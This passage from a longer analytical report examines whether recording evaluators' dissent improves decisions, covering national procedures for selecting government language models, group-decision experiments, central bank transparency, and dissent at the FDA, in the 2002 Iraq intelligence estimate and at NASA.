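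Japan's Digital Agency received fifteen applications and selected seven on 6 March 2026. ASCII.jp's *デジタル庁、国産LLM7件を選定 政府AIで8月から試用へ* lists the selected models, including ones from NEC, Fujitsu, SoftBank and NTT Data. The criteria required "excellent" results on the exam. The agency's slides don't include the weights, pass mark, scores, judges' names or reasons for the eight rejections. A rejected company that wanted to do what Motif did would therefore have had far less information to use.

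One of Japan's winners, Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B from KDDI and ELYZA, would probably have failed in South Korea's selection because ELYZA built it on an open model from Meta. Japan required companies to say whether their models were original or derived from another, but accepted both. Japan's rule is more useful for officials who mainly need good Japanese on a secure server, while Korea's makes more sense if the worry is losing access to foreign models altogether.

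Passing the exam only got a model into a trial. Gennai opened to about 180,000 officials in May 2026, and the agency planned blind tests from September to November, in which officials would see answers from two models without knowing which was which and pick the better one. The tests would compare the Japanese models with those already on the platform. The agency planned to try models from only five of the seven companies. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, which announced the trial, doesn't explain what happened to the other two.

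Blind comparison resolves Motif's worry about famous brands. It also records disagreement without written dissents, since a result of 55 to 45 shows that nearly half the officials preferred the other answer. It can't show who was right, because an official who hasn't opened the file may prefer the more fluent summary. The agency would learn more from voters' reasons than from another thousand votes. *18万人の政府職員で国産AIを使って・育てる デジ庁の行政AI「源内」は最終実証フェーズへ* (福澤, 2026) reports that the agency also plans to study usage logs, "like" buttons and surveys. The agency expects to publish results around January 2027 and then buy the best models to use alongside foreign ones.

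### Britain and Taiwan test without buying

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and try to break the models' safeguards. It has relied on companies to give it access voluntarily, often before release. The government said from the start that the institute was not a regulator and that its tests would not certify any model as safe.

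The institute doesn't choose models for departments either. A British council that wanted a chatbot for its housing benefit files would run its own procurement, with its own evaluators. The council might learn from the institute's findings that a model is easy to jailbreak, but not how well it summarises scanned letters.

That purchase would fall under the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, if the contract were large enough. After a competitive tender, the council must send an "assessment summary" to every bidder whose tender it assessed before it publishes the award notice. The summary gives and explains the bidder's score on each criterion, and does the same for the winning tender, leaving out sensitive commercial details. The council must then normally wait eight working days before signing. If a losing bidder sues and notifies the council in that time, the council is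 automatically barred from signing until a court decides otherwise.

A company in Motif's position would therefore have received its rival's scores and the reasons for them without asking and without the rival's consent. The public would not have seen them, because the summaries go only to bidders. Departments can also buy AI through a framework, a standing agreement that works much like OneGov, and the duty to send summaries doesn't cover those orders.

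The summary explains the score that the evaluators agreed on. If four of the council's five testers rated the chatbot highly and the fifth did not, the council can meet its duty by explaining the final score. The Act separately requires buyers to keep, for three years, the records they consider sufficient to explain important decisions, but it doesn't mention dissenting evaluators.

British judges have sometimes wanted a fuller record of evaluators' discussions. In *Lancashire Care NHS Foundation Trust v Lancashire County Council* (2018), decided under the previous rules, the High Court set aside the award of a children's health contract to Virgin Care because the notes of the evaluators' meetings didn't adequately show why the panel chose its scores. A council that recorded the fifth tester's objection, and why the other four weren't persuaded, would be in a better position than Lancashire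 was.

Taiwan's digital ministry also tests models without choosing among them, but on subjects much closer to office work. *台灣主權 AI 評測出爐 近40家業者參與、4家國產模型表現亮眼*, an article on 聯合新聞網, the news site of the United Daily News, reports that a state evaluation centre gives models the Chinese and social studies papers from the past five years of university entrance exams. The centre also asks questions on which Taiwanese society has a fair degree of consensus, to see how well a model understands "Taiwanese values". Nearly 40 local companies have taken part, as have OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

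The test is free, while companies estimate that a commercial one costs NT$1 million to 2 million. However, a model's training data may have included the exam papers, a problem Japan's method avoids. The ministry publishes a result only if the company agrees. Companies with poor results have little reason to agree, so a buyer who sees four good scores can't tell how many bad ones were left unpublished.

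### The four compared

All four governments have published some of their criteria, but none of these documents contains a rule like the US Army's on minority opinions. Korea's scores and the UK's summaries give a panel's combined mark. Japan's blind tests come closest to recording disagreement, but they show only how users were split, not their reasons. Where the table has "not mentioned", judges may still have recorded their disagreements in unpublished files.

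| | Who tests | Who decides | Are scores published? | Is disagreement among judges recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's contest | Artificial Analysis, NIA, ten experts and 234 users | Ministry of Science and ICT | Yes, nine days after the result and with the teams' consent | Not mentioned; one expert mark per team |
| Japan's Gennai | Digital Agency by exam, then officials in blind tests | Digital Agency | Not for the exam; a summary of the trial is due around January 2027 | Not mentioned for the exam; blind votes can show a split |
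| UK purchase after a tender | The buyer's own evaluators | The buyer | To the bidders only | Not mentioned; the buyer explains the agreed score |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute's staff | Nobody; it doesn't select models | Some findings | No selection panel |
| Taiwan's tests | State evaluation centre | Nobody; each buyer chooses for itself | Only if the company agrees | Not mentioned, even for the questions on values |

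## Does dissent help a group reach the right decision?

South Korea's science ministry published one combined score from its ten experts, so outsiders can't tell whether they agreed. The missing detail matters only if disagreement carries information or changes how a group thinks. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s, mostly by asking small groups to choose between job candidates. The experimenters write the candidates' files, so they know which candidate is best. An agency choosing a chatbot doesn't know in advance which one is best.

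### When each member holds part of the evidence

Suppose three testers at the housing agency are comparing Chatbot A with Chatbot B. Between them they have eleven equally important findings, seven in favour of A and four in favour of B. All three know the four findings for B and one of the findings for A. Each also knows two findings for A that the others don't, perhaps from testing a different kind of file. Each tester therefore knows three findings for A and four for B, and prefers B. If they vote, B wins 3-0. If they first pool what they know, A wins by seven findings to four.

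*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether groups find the better option by talking. Students in groups of four read descriptions of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. When every member read the full descriptions, 83% of groups chose A. In other groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones. Together, the members of these groups still had all the facts, but no one member did, a situation psychologists call a hidden profile. The students knew that their colleagues might have different information, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

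Discussion didn't fill the gaps in what each member knew. A fact that four people know is more likely to come up than a fact only one person knows, because any of the four can mention it. People also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already like. After the discussion, students remembered more good points about the winner than before, although most had already read those points in their own files. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, add that people can't remember everything and tend to remember facts that favour their first choice. An evaluation board that can consult its notes during discussion should do somewhat better than the students, who had to hand their files back.

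Many later experiments found the same problem. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the evidence was split in this way. The British Psychological Society describes another meta-analysis, covering 4,795 groups. Groups tended to decide better when members shared information that only one of them had, but groups that talked more tended to share less of it. Telling a board to talk for longer is therefore unlikely to be enough.

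### Groups that start out divided

Disagreement did not help groups choose A in Stasser and Titus's experiment. In some groups, they arranged the files so that two members would lean towards B and two towards C, expecting the argument to bring out the case for A. Only 12% of these groups chose A, against 24% of the groups whose files all pointed to B, a difference that could be chance. The seven groups that chose A each happened to include at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

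Two decades later, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) ran a better test in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. The 1985 files hadn't reliably produced the intended disagreement, so the researchers first asked each student for a private preference, then used those preferences to form groups of three.

The students had to hire a pilot for an airline. Candidate C had seven advantages and three disadvantages, and each of the other three candidates had four advantages and six disadvantages. But each student's file listed only three advantages and three disadvantages for C, and four advantages and two disadvantages for each of the others. The students studied their files for 25 minutes and then handed them in. The researchers told each group that one candidate was clearly the best and that the group's decision had to be unanimous.

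| How the group began | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Divided, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Divided, and one member preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Dissent helped even when every member was wrong. The divided groups had something to argue about, so they talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 in the united groups, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. One united group named its candidate without discussing any facts. The divided groups did better because they spent more of their discussion on candidate C. A lone dissenter helped as much as a three-way split.

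The evidence that a mistaken dissenter helps is fairly weak, though. The effect is only just statistically significant, and three-quarters of those groups still hired the wrong pilot. *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001) reports an earlier experiment on appointing a professor, in which disagreement also brought out more of the unshared facts. But only 5% of the groups with a lone dissenter made the right choice.

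A dissenter who was right made a much larger difference. But in 16 of the 42 groups that had one, that person agreed to a worse candidate because the group had to be unanimous. If the fifth tester of the housing chatbot gave in the same way, the decision-maker would see a unanimous report. A rule like the US Army's on minority opinions would at least let the tester put her reasons in the file.

Arguments can also harm a group's work. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite studies in which teams with more conflict were less productive, because quarrels create tension and distract people from the work. But doing badly may also make teams quarrel more, so these studies don't settle which causes which.

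None of the benefits appear if the dissenter keeps quiet. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out how much silence a group can afford, using teams of AI agents that discuss a question and then answer it. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority around it sometimes states the majority's answer anyway. Whether a correct minority can win the others over depends on how often this happens. The critical rate is:

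critical rate of withholding = γ ÷ (γ + a)

Here *a* is the chance that an agent that publicly goes along with the majority also comes to believe the majority's answer, and γ is how strongly visible dissent moves agents towards the right answer, minus how strongly it moves them towards the wrong one. In one of the researchers' illustrations, *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, which gives a threshold of 0.6 ÷ (0.5 + 0.6), or about 55%. If agents hide their disagreement less often than that, a small correct minority grows from round to round, and if they hide it more often, the minority disappears.

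In tests with nine language models, Mansuri and colleagues found that discussion added less as teams moved further above their critical rate. Agents instructed to answer honestly withheld less, and their teams gained more. Models that reason at length before answering spoke up more often, but they also privately adopted the majority's answer more readily, so their teams stayed above the critical rate. Nobody has measured these rates for a board of human evaluators, but the paper's model suggests that inviting people to speak up won't help much if they have already come to accept the majority's view.

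### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

If an agency's testers all agree, it could ask one of them to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied whether a devil's advocate like this helps a group as much as someone who actually disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant saw arguments that appeared to come from three other people but that the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In some versions, the third argued for a high sum, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had visibly asked for a devil's advocate. The wording of the argument was identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the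 case, and those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly defended their original position.

In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted and graded the solutions people came up with. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose personal opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, even the advocate who really held the view they were told to argue. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained that you can't really argue with a person who is pretending.

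These experiments measured what individuals thought and wrote, not whether a group chose correctly. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) made their experiment more like a workplace by recruiting 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies. They observed whether groups of three looked mainly for information that supported the option they preferred. Real disagreement within the group reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

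Appointing a devil's advocate seems to be better than having none. In their 2006 article, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews of earlier studies in which devil's advocates improved group decisions, though they note that the benefit may come from the structure a devil's advocate gives a discussion. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that kept putting money into a losing option. Groups that were truly divided and also used a devil's advocate did this less.

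Software can now act as the critic. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three people a hidden profile about hiring a professor. The groups discussed it in an online chat, some of them with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5. The assistant summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and raised an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It wasn't told which candidate was best. All three members voted for the right person in 15 of 46 groups (33%) without the assistant. They did so in 26 of 46 groups (57%) when it wrote to the whole group, and in the same number when it wrote privately to each member.

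This is a large improvement, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slight to very large. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the devil's advocate from that of the summaries, which nearly everybody received. The groups earned a bonus for choosing the right candidate unanimously, so part of the gain may come from software that helped them reach any agreement. An evaluation board could try something similar at little cost, although a board comparing chatbots shouldn't let a bidder's model run its meeting.

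### What an official can learn from a split vote

Disagreement can also help an official who wasn't present for the discussion. Suppose five evaluators each judge whether a model is acceptable. Each is right 70% of the time, whether or not the model is acceptable, and their mistakes are independent. Before testing, the model is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable.

The majority is right when three, four or all five evaluators are right. The chances of these results are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%, which add up to about 84%. So a majority of five mediocre evaluators is right much more often than any one of them.

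The size of the majority is further evidence of whether a model is acceptable. The odds that it is acceptable start at 1 to 1. An evaluator is 70% likely to approve an acceptable model and 30% likely to approve an unacceptable one, so each vote for approval multiplies the odds by 70/30, or 7/3, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. Opposing votes cancel out, so the final odds depend only on the margin between the two sides.

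| Vote for approval | Calculation | Odds that the model is acceptable | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | (7/3)⁵ | 69 to 1 | 98.6% |
| 4-1 | (7/3)³ | 12.7 to 1 | 92.7% |
| 3-2 | 7/3 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |

A 3-2 vote is worth no more than the opinion of a single evaluator.

Now suppose that approving a bad model does four times as much harm as refusing a good one. Approval then makes sense only if the model is more than four times as likely to be good as bad, which means the chance that it is good must be above 80%. An official who hears only that the board voted to approve will put that chance at 84% and approve the model. If she knows that the vote was 3-2, she will put it at 70% and refuse.

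Across 1,000 such models, an official who always follows the majority wrongly approves about 82 and wrongly refuses about 82. If a wrong refusal counts as one point of harm and a wrong approval as four, the total is about 410 points. If the panel records its vote count, the official can also refuse after a 3-2 vote for approval. She then makes more mistakes, wrongly approving about 15 models and wrongly refusing about 236, but the total falls to about 300 points because most of the mistakes are wrong refusals.

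Recording the split helps only when one mistake is worse than the other. If approving an unacceptable model and rejecting an acceptable one are equally bad, the decision-maker should approve any model that is more likely than not to be acceptable, so a 70% chance is enough. A record of the split probably wouldn't change the decision on a chatbot that drafts appointment letters, but it could reverse the decision on a chatbot whose summaries lead to people being refused benefits, or on a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

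### When the evaluators share a mistake

These figures are based on the assumption that evaluators make independent mistakes, but their mistakes are rarely entirely independent. Evaluators may use the same test files, believe the same vendor claim or listen to the same confident colleague.

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a simple example. Three people have to decide whether a suspect is guilty. All of them know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each knows a different piece that points to innocence. Each person therefore sees more evidence of guilt than of innocence and votes guilty. A 3-0 vote would be strong evidence if their judgements were independent, but all three votes are based on the same two facts. Together they know three facts that point to innocence and two that point to guilt, so this is another hidden profile, and their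 unanimous verdict is wrong.

Suppose that, in the five-evaluator example, all five rely entirely on the same vendor report in half of all evaluations. The report is right 70% of the time, and they all vote the same way. In the other half they judge independently, as before. The official can't tell which kind of evaluation she has. After a 5-0 vote for approval, the chance that the model is acceptable is now 74%, below the 80% she needs. After a 4-1 vote for approval, it is still 92.7%.

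The single vote against makes approval safer, because it proves that the five weren't all repeating the same report. Real evaluators usually share some but not all of their evidence, so a dissenting vote would seldom support approval this clearly. But an official has good reason to ask how a board became unanimous, because the vote count doesn't show this.

The two halves of this research also call for conflicting procedures. An official can count votes properly only if evaluators judge before they influence one another, but evaluators have to talk to find a hidden profile. An agency can do both if each evaluator first writes down a rating and reasons, the board then discusses them, and everyone rates again. The Army's rules let evaluators skip the individual ratings, which saves time but leaves the official with only the opinions formed after the discussion.

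### When members know that others will read the record

Unlike students in a laboratory, evaluators may put their careers at risk by disagreeing, and they may argue differently if they know who will read the record. The best evidence on this comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to prepare the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes before erasing them and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later decided to publish all new ones five years after each meeting.

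Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned Congress that members of its interest-rate committee couldn't test half-formed ideas if the public would soon read them. He feared the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage later found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman after the committee decided in 1993 to publish its transcripts.

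Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software that sorts speech into topics to compare what members said before and after 1993. Meetings became more scripted, with more numbers and less back and forth. Because the economy was changing too, the researchers also compared newer members with experienced ones, since publicity should have more effect on newcomers, who still have a reputation to make.

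The newcomers' behavior changed in two ways. In the discussion of the economy that opened each meeting, for which members could prepare, they used more numbers and covered more topics, which suggests that they had prepared more. In the debate on interest rates that followed, they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, once said that a young, career-minded president with a family to feed tends to oppose the governors more gently.

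To weigh better preparation against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how much the topics one member raised reappeared in colleagues' later remarks. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, particularly over Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the gain from better preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity. But colleagues can take up a newcomer's topics without setting better interest rates, so this measure doesn't show whether the rates improved.

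An evaluator who writes a minority opinion has a much smaller audience, usually one official and perhaps an advisory council, so both effects may be weaker. The fifth tester might check her long files twice before she signs an objection, which would be a benefit. She might also decide not to object if the official who reads her opinion has a say in her next promotion. Few members of a central bank committee depend on their chairman for promotion.

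Like the FOMC, the Bank of England publishes how each member of its rate-setting committee voted. This lets outsiders check whether the committee later moved toward the minority's view. The economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen did so in 2004 and found that the votes helped to predict future changes in interest rates. When outvoted members wanted a higher rate, the committee was more likely to raise it later, a pattern that the published decisions alone would not have shown.

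The pattern doesn't prove that the minority was right. Interest rates tend to move in the same direction for months, so cautious members will often follow colleagues who wanted to move quickly, whether or not speed was wise. The outvoted members also stayed on the committee and could keep arguing, whereas a board that evaluates a chatbot normally breaks up after the award, so its dissenters can argue only through what they wrote down.

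## What happened when dissent was on the record before a risky approval?

People who review a new drug or a spacecraft often get one chance to object before an official makes a decision that is hard to undo, whereas central bankers vote again at the next meeting. Several agencies have recorded reviewers' objections in writing for decades, so outsiders can trace what happened to some of those objections.

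Some dissents changed the decision, some didn't but helped someone correct it later, and some had no effect. Famous cases are a poor guide to how common each outcome was, because a dissent usually becomes famous only after events seem to prove it right.

### Disagreement inside the FDA

At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and other specialists each review a company's application in writing, and a senior official decides. A reviewer who opposes approval can say so in the review and appeal if the official approves the drug anyway. In 2016 Ellis Unger, a senior FDA scientist, appealed to the commissioner against the approval of eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The commissioner let the approval stand, and the FDA published the dispute.

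The FDA must publish its reviews of a new type of drug within 30 days of approving it. MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, searched the published files of all 174 such drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. Reviewers or managers had disagreed in 42 of them (24%). They disagreed about whether to approve the drug in 12 files, about which patients should get it in 10, and about conditions such as safety warnings or follow-up studies in 35. Some files contained more than one type of disagreement.

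Most of these disputes were between different specialisms, or between specialists and managers. Medical reviewers took part in six disputes over approval and opposed the drug in five of them. Office directors took part in five and opposed it in none. The study includes only approved drugs, which may explain this difference, though managers might also be more lenient than their staff. When an office director agreed with the sceptics, the FDA would normally have refused the drug, so dissents that changed the decision are largely missing from the study.

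The FDA required a follow-up study or a formal risk management plan for 11 of the 12 drugs whose approval was disputed. These conditions may have been a compromise with the dissenters, but the FDA also attaches conditions to drugs that nobody opposed, so the figure doesn't show how much the dissent contributed.

MacGregor and colleagues didn't check whether the disputed drugs were less safe. The European Medicines Agency's records would be a good place to look. When its committee of national experts can't reach consensus, EU law requires the opinion to set out the majority and divergent positions, with the grounds for each, and the agency publishes them. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether drugs that drew divergent opinions later had more safety problems.

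Comparing drugs approved with and without recorded objections wouldn't show what recording the dissent achieved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that regulators approve 50 drugs over objections and 150 without any, and that 10 of the contested drugs (20%) and 6 of the uncontested ones (4%) later turn out to have a serious safety problem. The reviewers were evidently good at spotting difficult drugs, but the same 16 drugs might have caused the same trouble if the objectors had kept quiet.

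Now suppose the objections led regulators to demand extra monitoring, which prevented half of the problems among the contested drugs. Five of the 50 would still go wrong, or 10%, compared with 4% of the others. The contested drugs would look worse even though the dissent had halved the number of problems. To measure the effect of recording dissent, researchers would need to compare similar contested cases in which some objections went on the record and others didn't.

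MacGregor and colleagues mention that the FDA had recently begun publishing one integrated review instead of a separate review from each specialism. This change might provide such a comparison, but it could also make disagreements harder for researchers to find.

### When the FDA goes against its advisers

The FDA can also ask a committee of outside experts to vote on a drug in public, though its officials don't have to follow the vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's eventual action matched 262 of the 298 comparable votes, or 88%. For new drugs, the rate of agreement depends on when it is measured.

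| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that were replaced by a later vote on the same drug. Many of its 20 approvals after a negative vote came years later, so they may not be cases of the FDA overruling its advisers. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one. Companies may have produced better evidence in the meantime, in which case the negative vote may have usefully delayed the drug until the evidence was good enough.

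But the advisers seldom judged the new evidence. Only eight drugs went back to a committee for a second vote. Six of them had lost the first vote, and all six won the second. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a research review, suggests that, to protect its reputation, the FDA avoids reconvening advisers before a controversial reversal. The voting figures can't establish that motive, since the FDA may also avoid meetings because they take a lot of time and effort to prepare.

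For three cancer drugs in the study, the committee advised waiting for trial results. The FDA waited on pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer, but approved selinexor and olaparib before the results arrived. Selinexor, a treatment for multiple myeloma, did well in its next trial. The FDA first approved olaparib for patients with advanced ovarian cancer, a somewhat different group from the one the committee had considered. In 2022 the manufacturer withdrew that use after a later trial suggested that these patients might die sooner on olaparib than on chemotherapy. In hindsight, the advisers' caution looks wise for olaparib and unnecessary for selinexor, though the FDA could not have known this when it approved them.

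Even when the advisers' vote matches the FDA's decision, they may not have influenced it. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have predicted the decision, or that the agency may have set up the meeting to favour the result it wanted. A yes-or-no vote also hides doubt. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* examined transcripts from 2008 to 2022 for cancer advisers who described struggling with the choice. The FDA has members explain their votes afterwards, and those explanations may be more useful to an official than the count.

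An agency can avoid an awkward vote by not asking for one. The FDA held 50 advisory committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

### Aducanumab, from the vote to the withdrawal

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. When more data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit.

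Some FDA officials thought the successful trial was good enough, but Tristan Massie, the agency's statistical reviewer, disagreed. The FDA gave both his review and a favourable one to the advisory committee that met in November 2020. Eight of the committee's 11 members said the successful trial, taken alone, didn't provide strong evidence that the drug worked, one said it did, and two were uncertain. Asked whether it could be treated as the main evidence given the other trial, ten said no and one was uncertain.

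The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021, but on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which gives patients early access to a drug based on an indirect measure, in this case the clearing of amyloid. The FDA had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote the study of advisory votes by Daval and colleagues. His involvement is a reason for some caution about the study, though anyone can check its counts against public records.

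European regulators saw the same trials and refused the drug. According to *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, the EMA worried about abnormalities in patients' brain scans and thought the link between removing amyloid and helping patients was unproven. It also distrusted Biogen's analyses because the company had devised them after stopping the trials, and their results were inconsistent.

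In the United States, the correction came from outside the FDA, which had approved the drug. Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, announced in April 2022 that it would cover aducanumab only for patients in clinical trials. At the end of that year, congressional investigators called the approval process "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive emails between the FDA and Biogen over 12 months, many of which the FDA hadn't properly documented.

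Biogen gave up aducanumab in January 2024 and ended the follow-up trial that the FDA had required. The company said it was moving the money to other projects and had no new concerns about safety or effectiveness. The trial was supposed to settle the dispute over whether the drug worked, so doctors will probably never know.

The committee's vote and Massie's review didn't stop the approval. But they probably made it easier for Medicare, hospitals and doctors to turn the drug down, since the case against it was already public and came from experts the FDA had chosen.

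The FDA's bet on amyloid looks better now than it did in 2021. A related antibody, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial, and in June 2023 an FDA committee voted 6-0 that the trial confirmed its benefit. But lecanemab's success doesn't strengthen the evidence for aducanumab that the advisers had voted on.

### A dissent printed inside the document

A US intelligence agency that disagrees with a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, can write its view into the text. The best-known example is the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. Most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, but the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence didn't add up to a compelling case. It thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had been trying to buy were probably for artillery rockets, not for enriching uranium, and that reports of Iraq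 seeking uranium in Africa were highly dubious.

The Energy Department, which employed the government's enrichment experts, agreed with the State Department about the tubes but joined the majority on the programme as a whole. A reader who looked only at the votes on the main conclusion would have missed that the best-qualified agency rejected some of the main evidence for it.

The estimate ran to more than 90 pages, and the bureau's doubt about the African uranium was in a separate annex, far from the passage it disputed. A few days later the government published a shorter version. It mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, without naming them, and left out the State Department's broader objection. Congress authorised war the following week. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read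 beyond the summary of the classified estimate. A White House official told reporters in July 2003 that President Bush hadn't read all of it either.

Inspectors found no active nuclear programme after the invasion. The dissent hadn't prevented the war, and it's unclear whether it would have if more people had read it, since many of the war's supporters had other reasons. But the Senate's investigators, who reported in 2004, could establish which agencies had doubted what. In 2007 the intelligence agencies adopted common standards that require analysts to explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives.

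The State Department's bureau was right to dissent from the nuclear judgement, but it accepted the majority's view that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was wrong. A decision-maker who used recorded dissent to find the weak points in the estimate would have found the nuclear judgement but missed the chemical and biological ones.

### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had hit its wing at launch. During the flight, engineers worried about the damage tried to get pictures of the wing, but managers didn't pursue the requests.

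NASA later adopted a formal procedure for dissent. When a manager makes a decision, staff can agree, disagree but support it, or disagree and ask for a higher-level review. If they ask for a review, the dissenter and the manager jointly write up the facts they agree on, their two positions and their reasons. This account goes to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to NASA's administrator. Under the US Army's rule on minority opinions, the dissent instead goes to the official who makes the original decision.

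Before the space shuttle Discovery launched in 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, went on the record as "no-go" because foam might come off another part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged.

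Discovery flew safely, but one safe flight is weak evidence of who was right. Even if the chance of serious damage had been 1 in 50, a safe flight would have been by far the most likely result. The dissent made Griffin explain publicly that the risk he was accepting was more to the shuttle than to the crew.

### What the Starliner inquiry found

The 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule was a harder test of the procedure. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the space station with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on board, and it temporarily could not fully control its movement. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts could safely return in it.

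During those weeks, there were rumours of formal dissents. The Space Review reported that NASA officials told journalists there was no consensus yet, and therefore nothing to dissent from. Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, said he was "hyper-focused" on combating "organizational silence". The officials' answer was correct under the rules, but a procedure that begins with a decision does little to help an engineer who can't get a hearing while colleagues are still deciding.

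Investigators interviewed 66 people for NASA's inquiry into Boeing's Starliner flight, published in February 2026. SpaceQ (2026) quotes their finding that staff saw leaders at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme as overly tolerant of risk and "dismissive of dissenting views". One interviewee stopped speaking up because they expected to be dismissed, according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026). Another complained that the teams had no clear way to resolve a conflict, the journalist Joey Roulette reported, although NASA had a written procedure for doing so.

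Several of the causes had little to do with anyone's willingness to listen. The meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one in case it decided how the crew would return, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Technical teams said they had too little time to study the data. Some felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. When the data are thin, the side that must supply the proof will usually lose.

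Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator after the flight, wrote that the wish to keep two companies flying astronauts had influenced discussions of risk. He judged that support for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds" (NASASpaceflight, 2026). More than 30 scheduled launch attempts before the flight had also worn people down (NASASpaceflight, 2026), and another objection would have looked like one more delay.

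The cautious side still won the main argument, over whether the crew should come home in Starliner. By August 2024 Boeing's managers were convinced that the crew could, but NASA overruled them and kept the astronauts on the station until a SpaceX capsule could collect them. The inquiry doesn't show that a formal dissent led to that decision, and NASA's other review procedures probably contributed.

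Starliner landed safely in September 2024 without its two astronauts. The sceptics' objections kept them in space for another six months. Another thruster failed on the way down, which left the capsule without a backup for one of its movements. According to the investigators, a crew on board would have died if the one remaining thruster had also failed. A fair judgement of the decision has to include that risk as well as the safe landing, which on its own makes the longer stay look unnecessary.

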